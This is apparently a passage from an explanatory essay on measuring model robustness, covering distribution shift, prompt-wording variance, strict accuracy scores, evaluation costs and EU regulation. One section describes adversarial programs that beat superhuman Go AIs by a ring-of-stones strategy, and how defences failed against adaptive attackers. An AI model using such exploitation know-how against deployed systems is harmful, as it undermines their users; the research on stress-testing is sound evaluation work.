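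The measure also requires enough models to fit a reliable trend line. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 standard classifiers. Romanou and colleagues tested eight language models, too few to distinguish an unusually fragile model from ordinary scatter around the trend.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why the line appears, and it also suggests when it should disappear. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers, and the two classes form two round clouds of points. The classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor $\alpha$, their spread $\sigma$ changes by a factor $\gamma$, and their centres also shift by an amount $\beta$ in some direction. Working out the accuracy before and after gives

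$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos\varphi$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit scale and $\varphi$ is the angle between the direction of the shift and the direction in which the classifier separates the classes. The first term is a straight line and is the same for every classifier. Only the second term can move a classifier off it.

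If the shift is unrelated to the classifier, its direction is effectively random. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, and $\cos\varphi$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Miller and colleagues' simulation has 100,000 dimensions, so $\cos\varphi$ is about 0.003 and all the classifiers end up very close to the line. An adversary who knows the classifier can instead choose the most harmful direction, where $\cos\varphi$ is −1, and the same amount of shift then has about 300 times the effect.

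Real photos don't form round clouds, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits several of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues found. A model that has already trained on other data may have learned something about the shift, so it needn't follow the same line as models without that training. ImageNet classifiers that had never trained on CIFAR-10 followed a different line from models that had, and lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set. Ordinary accuracy explained 93% of the variation in new accuracy when the team added noise with the same statistical structure as the photos, but only 44% when the noise lacked that structure.

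The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a test in which models look for tumours in images of tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on those from the new one, and 50% is no better than guessing. A hospital that chose among these models by ordinary accuracy could end up with a useless one.

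Misleading cues can also cause a model that scores well on familiar data to do poorly on new data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on photos that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. Using the background raises its score as long as new photos follow the same pattern, but lowers it when they show camels on grass.

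Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) criticize the benchmarks themselves in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derived the conditions under which new data can expose a model's reliance on a misleading cue, and showed that under those conditions ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data shouldn't rise together. Because the two do rise together on most leading benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues infer that these benchmarks don't test reliance on misleading cues, and so can't show whether a method for removing it works. They recommend using data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, changed the cues.

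Ordinary accuracy can track accuracy on new data even when models use shortcuts, so the correlation between the two doesn't prove that they don't. Ordinary accuracy may still predict performance well on new satellite images, for example, if those images resemble a rebuilt version of the original test more than they resemble a photo of a camel in a field instead of a desert. Choosing benchmarks by their results is also risky, because researchers who kept only the datasets where the correlation disappears could never find that competence brings robustness.

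Other researchers have found cases where higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower accuracy on new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several in real data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that errors in the data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can rely on, can be enough to produce this inverse relation.

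### What an average over new data can hide

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do better on a new dataset overall but worse on some groups of examples within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several tasks, then searched the new data for large groups of this kind.

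One task was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal. The models were trained on four collections of X-rays and tested on a fifth as new data. The correlation between the models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on all 71,433 new X-rays was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays, the correlation was −0.60.

Both can be true because the overall correlation depends on each group's size and on how much accuracy varies between models in that group. In an invented example, a weak model gets 72% right in the large group and 50% in the rest, while a strong model gets 70% and 90%. Overall accuracy rises from 67% to 75%, even though the strong model is slightly worse for more than three-quarters of the patients.

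A deliberate search for a pattern will often find one by chance. To guard against this, the researchers chose each group using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. The correlation stayed positive in random groups and nearly disappeared among the images models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The largest reversed group in each dataset made up about half of a set of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photos, and 6% of a set of sketches.

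These results show that an average can hide a reversal, but they are weaker evidence about who is affected. In the chest X-ray group, 68% of images had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the new images. That difference is too small to help a hospital pick out the patients for whom the stronger model is worse. In the conference version, the researchers write that the overall line "can be an artifact" of mixing different examples, which is more cautious than the "is often" in the other version.

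### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Nobody was trying to make the models fail with any of this new data. The board game Go is a good test of deliberate attack because programs play it so much better than people do. Two players take turns placing stones, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board.

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. *World's Top-Ranked Korean Player, Given Two Stones, Beats AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that most experts had not expected Shin to win the match and thought even one win would be a success.

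Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo examined roughly 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players, it lost 72% of the games.

Amateurs can beat the attacking program at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then leaves undefended until it is too late. Human experts have learned to use this strategy without a computer's help and have beaten several superhuman programs with it.

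High average performance gives little protection against deliberate attack because an attacker can choose how often a weakness comes up. A program might win every game except those that reach one unusual kind of position, which occurs once in 10,000 ordinary games. It would win 99.99% of ordinary games, but none against an opponent who can always steer the game into that position. Raising its score in ordinary games would not prevent this unless the improvement removed every weakness an opponent can reach.

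The attack took a lot of work to develop. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, and they used up to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, or about 2,000 days on a single graphics processor of the type they used. But an expert who has learned the attack can use it without repeating that computation.

### Defences against known and new attacks

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to train KataGo on positions from the known attack. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's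 design.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks (December 2023) | 91% | 512 |
| Training on known attacks (December 2023) | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

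(The rows for one defence can involve different attackers, so they don't show the effect of extra search alone.)

None of the defences stopped the new attackers. Most of the attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, but the one in the first row instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. People find the variations about equally easy to deal with, whereas what KataGo learned from one didn't carry over reliably to the next.

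The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the work by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. After the nine rounds, the attacker that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move won 4% at 4,096.

Testing only with old attacks would have made the defences look far better. The version of KataGo trained on known attacks never lost to Wang and colleagues' original attacker. After the nine rounds, KataGo also beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time, as long as it had some time to search. Defending against a fixed attack was easy. A system can therefore score near the maximum on a fixed list of attacks and still be easy to beat, so a useful test needs attackers who can adapt to the defence. It also needs to report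 how much computing power the attackers had, because a system that withstands attackers with little computing power may fail against those with more.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues exclude strong attacks from their claim, so the Go results don't contradict it, but those results are strong evidence against extending the claim to such attacks. Wang and colleagues chose Go partly because KataGo's opponents always try to beat it, which should have favoured robustness. But KataGo learned by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this left it with little practice against unfamiliar strategies. The robots that had practised only with objects in fixed positions seem to have had the same problem.

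### Do larger language models resist more?

In tests on language models, too, whether competence protects a model depends on the kind of change. *FLUKE* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school maths problems and scored each on how much a change to the question affected it, where lower is better.

| Change | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
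| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of all changes except negation (calculated) | 9.2% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

Moving from the smallest model to the middle one helped a great deal with spelling and other surface changes, but much less with negation, which often changes what a question means. *FLUKE* describes the benefits of size beyond 70 billion parameters as diminishing, but the largest model scored worse than the middle one on seven of the eleven changes. Most of those differences are only a few points, so they may be due to chance.

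*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) found that larger language models aren't consistently more robust to deliberate attacks unless they have explicit safety training.

### When does a separate score add information?

One way to decide whether a benchmark measures something new is to check how closely its scores follow general ability. Ren and colleagues (2024) did this for AI safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, correlating dozens of models' scores on each benchmark with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They want safety research to focus on goals that can be separated from general capability.

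Miller and colleagues ran what amounts to the same test for robustness, using ordinary accuracy instead of general capability. Scores on the rebuilt ImageNet test track ordinary accuracy almost perfectly, while scores on the Camelyon17 tissue test have no precise relationship with it.

A correlation has to be very high before a second score becomes redundant. If the relation between capability and robustness is a straight line with correlation $r$, the spread in robustness that remains among models of equal capability is

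$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

as a share of the original spread. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, where $r$ is about 0.998, only 6% of the spread remains. At a correlation of 0.9, which sounds high, 44% remains. For the seven robot models in LIBERO-MOR, with a correlation of 0.85, the figure is 53%, which fits the 7-point gap there between two models with the same ordinary score.

A low correlation with accuracy isn't enough to show that a robustness benchmark measures something useful, because a score full of random error won't correlate with anything. Random error could partly explain the weak link between accuracy and prompt robustness among the 15 agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, since one of their two benchmarks had only 26 tasks. Testers can check by repeating the measurement. If one model's robustness score varies as much between repeats as scores vary between models, the benchmark adds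 only noise.

A high correlation can also mislead, because it may come from including very weak models or hide a reversal like the one in the chest X-rays. It also depends on how the tester scores robustness. In Recht and colleagues' results, better classifiers had higher accuracy on the new photos and lost fewer points, but the best one had a larger percentage increase in errors than AlexNet. Ren and colleagues' test could therefore count the same photos as redundant or informative, depending on which of these three measures a benchmark reported.

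Even if accuracy and robustness were perfectly correlated, a separate robustness score would be redundant only for ranking models. A hospital may still need to know whether a model with 95% accuracy on a benchmark will get 94% or 80% right on images from its own scanner. If every model loses 15 points, the ranking stays the same, but they may all be too inaccurate to use.

Models that do better on an image benchmark have also done better on new photos collected in the same way, so consistently that a separate robustness score adds almost nothing to the ranking. Strong models have also handled small changes in prompts clearly better than weak ones, but models of similar accuracy have differed in how well they handle them. High accuracy has sometimes not carried over at all to new hospitals or moved objects, and near-perfect models have dropped to the level of guessing or failed most of their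 tasks. Competence has protected least reliably against deliberate attack, to which even Go programs with superhuman skill were vulnerable.

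## How is robustness reported, and what does it cost to measure?

Measuring robustness produces a grid of scores, one for each item in each configuration, which the tester has to reduce to a few numbers that other people can use. The four main ways to do this can give very different impressions of the same results. The table applies them to the two gpt-oss models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested on 100 BoolQ questions in 24 configurations.

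| What the tester reports | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all configurations | 94% | 94% |
| Strict accuracy (calculated) | 72–78% | 50–56% |
| Accuracy and output consistency, side by side | 94% and 78% | 94% and 56% |
| Consistency beyond what accuracy predicts (calculated) | +55 points | +33 points |

(The published figures only narrow strict accuracy down to a range. The last row subtracts the random baseline, which is about 23% for a model with 94% accuracy.)

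### Which number suits which decision?

Average accuracy over many wordings estimates how many people will get a right answer when each asks a question once in their own words, so it suits a company choosing a model for a large number of users. The two gpt-oss models are equally good by this measure.

A developer can reduce the average drop by adding harmless changes to the list. If typos lower a model's score by 10 points and nine other changes have no effect, the average drop is only 1 point. The drop also depends on the original wording, because if a model does badly with that wording, its score can't fall as far. Romanou and colleagues also report the range, the gap between a model's best and worst scores within a family of changes. For Llama 3.1 70B, even the most harmful kind of paraphrase caused no drop on average, but the range was 2.4 points.

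An average also hides how low scores fall on the worst wordings. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests reporting several percentiles of a model's scores across prompt templates. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile is roughly what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile is a low-end figure for users who know nothing about writing prompts.

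Strict accuracy is more useful when nobody will check the answers and a single failure would do serious harm. But a developer can raise it by testing fewer or milder configurations, so a strict score means little unless the tester also publishes the list of configurations.

Reporting accuracy and consistency together helps an operator see whether a model keeps failing on the same items. Both numbers are necessary because consistency alone is very easy to game. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) propose a stability score for each prompt, which compares a model's reply to the original prompt with its replies to versions that differ in tone, length or punctuation. They found that none of 11 models was stable in every respect. But the score doesn't measure whether the replies are correct. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would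 get a perfect score, while a model that gave the same correct answer in different words would lose points.

Robustness adjusted for accuracy, such as the effective robustness described in the previous section, mostly interests researchers, who may want to know whether a training method made a model more robust or just more accurate. When two models have the same accuracy, the adjustment gives a buyer no new information because it subtracts the same amount from both scores. The gpt-oss models, for example, are 22 points apart with or without it. When two models differ in accuracy, the result depends on the scores predicted from their accuracies, so a developer could make its model look good by basing the predictions on fragile models.

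### Strict scores for current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 current models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team wrote 136 families of four similar questions and ran each question six times. They used these runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

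| Model | Accuracy | One question right 4 times out of 4 | Whole family right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

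The strict scores are much further apart than the accuracies, but they rank the 18 models in almost the same order, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. The strict score therefore adds very little here for someone who only wants to know which model is best. It matters more to someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised, who might not guess that a model with 97% accuracy can have a failure in one family out of seven.

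Kelly and colleagues also checked how much of the family score follows from the scores on single questions. If failures on the four questions were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score would be

$$0.938^4 \approx 77.4\%$$

The real figure was 80.5%. The 12 best models actually scored 1.9 to 7.8 points above this prediction, so failing one question was only weak evidence that a model would fail the similar ones. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect family score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

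These scores reflect more than robustness to wording. The four questions in a family test the same skill but can have different answers, so they are closer to new questions than to paraphrases. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, which makes failures more common than they would be on a random set of easy questions. Strict scoring also magnifies other problems, such as refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of runs, but this lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

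### How many runs does it take?

Running 100 items in 24 configurations takes 2,400 runs for each model. A tester who only wants the average accuracy over wordings can instead give each item one wording picked at random, which takes 100 runs, the same as an ordinary benchmark. This is also safer than using one wording throughout, because an unlucky choice of wording affects a single item instead of all of them. But since the model sees each item only once, the tester can't tell whether a different wording would have changed its answer to any item.

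A second random wording for each item is enough to estimate prompt variance, the variation within items. If the model gets item $i$ right in a share $p_i$ of wordings, the chance that two wordings picked independently get different marks is

$$p_i(1-p_i) + (1-p_i)p_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

The probability that an item's two marks differ is twice the item's variance across wordings, so prompt variance averaged over all items is half the rate at which the two marks differ.

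Suppose a tester runs 1,000 items in two wordings each, and the marks differ on 80 of them. The rate is 8%, so the estimate of prompt variance is 0.04. The 95% margin of error on the rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

which puts prompt variance between about 0.032 and 0.048. If the model's accuracy were 90%, its brittleness share would be about 44%. All this takes 2,000 runs, fewer than the full grid for 100 items. (If the tester has only a small pool of $K$ wordings and always picks two different ones, the estimate needs multiplying by $(K-1)/K$. With four wordings, that lowers it by a quarter.)

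Spreading the runs over more items can also make the estimate more precise. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's items are unstable, meaning that a model gets each of them right in half of the wordings, and its marks on the other items never change. Two randomly chosen wordings will then give different marks on about 8% of the items. Testing 100 items in 24 configurations estimates that rate with a margin of about 3.6 points, because the result depends heavily on how many of the unstable items are among the 100. Using the same 2,400 runs to test 1,200 items in two wordings each reduces the margin to about 1.5 points.

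Testing only two wordings is a poor way to find rare failures, though. If an item fails in one of 24 wordings, a test that uses two of them has only an 8% chance of including the one that fails. Two invented models, each tested on 100 items, show how much such a test can miss.

| | Fails 96 items in one wording each and 4 items in every wording | Fails 16 items in half of the wordings and never fails the other 84 |
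|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Chance that two different wordings get different marks | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Strict accuracy over 24 wordings | 0% | 84% |

These models would look almost identical on a test with two wordings per item, even though the first model gets no item right every time. Measuring strict accuracy, or identifying which items are safe to leave to a model, takes more runs.

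Running each wording only once, as in Romanou and colleagues' experiment, mixes the effect of wording with chance. A third run that repeats the first wording exactly would help separate the two. If marks differ on 8% of items between wordings and on 5% between identical runs, the variance due to wording is half of the 3-point difference, or 0.015. This takes 3,000 runs for 1,000 items.

The number of runs is only a rough guide to the price. Kelly and colleagues used 3,264 runs for each model, but GPT-6.2 Astra spent an average of about 200 tokens thinking about each answer and Gemini 4 Neon about 9,900. (Providers count these tokens differently, so the comparison is approximate.)

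Writing and checking the questions can also take a lot of work. Kelly and colleagues discarded families whose first question too many people got wrong, which left 251. They then discarded another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording, an incorrect answer key or a version that had drifted too far from the original. Without that check, many of the failures they counted might have been caused by flawed questions.

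### Estimating many wordings from few runs

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) shows what it costs to run something close to the full grid on a large scale. It varied the instructions, the number of solved examples, and how the prompt labelled, separated and ordered the answer options, producing more than 6,500 versions of each of 7,800 multiple-choice questions. Collecting about 250 million answers from a handful of small open-weight models took around 5,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost over $25,000 to rent. That is only about a hundredth of a cent per answer, but Habba and colleagues considered it too expensive to do the same with commercial models.

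On HellaSwag, the accuracy of one model, OLMo, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Such extreme results may reflect the layout of the options more than the model's knowledge. One of the orders put the correct option first, so a model that strongly tends to choose the first option would do extremely well with that order and badly with most others. Models answered some questions correctly in every version and others incorrectly in every version, so one run would have been enough for those questions.

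PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues developed, avoids most of these runs by predicting their results. It gives each prompt template $i$ a score $\theta_i$ for how much it helps the model, and each item $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$. The chance of a correct answer is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The tester runs a small sample of the grid, chosen so that every template and every item appears about equally often. A program finds the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results and uses them to predict the rest of the grid. It can also use features of each template, such as its line breaks and colons, to improve the predictions.

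Testing all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions with 100 templates would take about 1.4 million runs. Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates of how scores vary across those templates from about 28,000 runs, the equivalent of two ordinary evaluations. The median is the easiest figure to estimate. Extremes such as the 5th percentile, which matters most to a cautious user, need more runs.

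PromptEval estimates the average score for each template, so it doesn't show how many individual answers change between templates. Its basic formula also assumes that a helpful template helps on every item, but Sadrieh's experiments, described earlier, suggest that a template's effect depends heavily on the item. The resulting errors may largely cancel out in an average, but they would matter to anyone who used the filled-in grid to decide which items were safe.

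*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) presents a newer method that is simpler than PromptEval and sometimes more accurate. It assumes that the templates' success rates follow a smooth curve, built from one or more Beta distributions, and estimates the shape of that curve from a few runs per template. With 300 runs on MMLU data, the average error in the estimated distribution of scores was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the basic version of PromptEval. The version of PromptEval that uses features of the templates was more accurate than the new method on BIG-bench Hard and, with more runs, on MMLU.

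Tironi and colleagues apply the same idea to repeated success. From ten runs of each task, they estimated the chance that a model would succeed 60 times out of 60, with an average error of 4.9 points. Raising each task's observed success rate to the 60th power gave an error of 12 points. Direct counting works better once a tester has as many runs as the target requires. An estimate based on ten runs also depends on the assumed curve to account for failures too rare to have appeared yet, so relying on it would be risky where a rare failure could do serious harm.

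Testers also need to decide how many wordings to use. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) suggests first choosing an acceptable error, such as 1 point with 90% confidence, and then running a cheap model on many random rewordings (100 in the paper's experiments). The tester finds the smallest number of rewordings that would nearly always have given a result within that error, and uses that number for the expensive models. The number found with Llama 3.1 8B was a safe estimate for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The number varied by benchmark and model, so no single figure will suit every test.

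### What leaderboards report

HELM, Stanford University's test suite, was an early attempt to report robustness routinely. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) scored 30 models on seven kinds of measure so that measures other than accuracy wouldn't be neglected. To measure robustness, they altered each question, for example by adding typos, and used the model's worst result across the versions. The whole evaluation took 17.4 million queries, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

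Liang and colleagues report "strong correlations" between accuracy and robustness in every scenario, and the same model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came first on both. This was partly inevitable, because a model's worst-case accuracy can't be higher than its ordinary accuracy if the original question is among the versions tested. There were also large exceptions, which a buyer relying on the correlation would have missed. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the questions were altered.

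A year after the original benchmark, the HELM team released *HELM Lite*, a smaller benchmark of general capabilities (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*). The existing results remain public, but systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that Stanford doesn't plan to add new evaluations to the official leaderboards. Buyers therefore can't expect HELM to provide robustness scores for models released since then.

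Kelly and colleagues write that few other benchmarks for leading models measure whether a model succeeds repeatedly or copes with different versions of a question, and that they know of none that tests both on basic text and image tasks. They now publish such scores on a public leaderboard. To make it harder for developers to train on the questions, they released only 112 of the 544.

### What European law requires

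Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in health care, education and policing, to be both accurate and robust. A provider probably can't meet the robustness requirement just by reporting high accuracy. The system has to meet both requirements throughout its life and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers have to demonstrate this in a formal assessment before they put the system on the market.

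The Act leaves the details to technical standards, and its provisions take effect in stages from August 2024, partly to allow time to write those standards. By late 2025, according to Tamponi and colleagues, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, a technical report surveying ways to assess neural networks. The report defines robustness as maintaining the same level of performance under any circumstances. No real system could meet that definition if it were taken literally. Another standard in the series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, was in preparation and was expected to include tests and metrics, but also only for neural networks.

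Tamponi and colleagues argue that such general standards leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. For example, one provider could report average performance over a few mild changes while another reported strict accuracy under much harsher ones. A regulator would have no agreed way to compare the two. Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding standards for particular fields that identify the relevant risks and suitable tests. A standard for medical imaging might specify which scanners and radiation doses a system has to handle.

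A set list of changes would remove the easiest way to inflate a robustness score, which is to choose the changes oneself. But developers could then train their systems on the listed changes without making them robust to others. KataGo's developer trained it on a known attack, and it remained vulnerable to new ones. Tamponi and colleagues want to keep the tests in a repository that regulators and providers can update. This would help only if new tests arrived faster than developers could tune their systems to the old ones.
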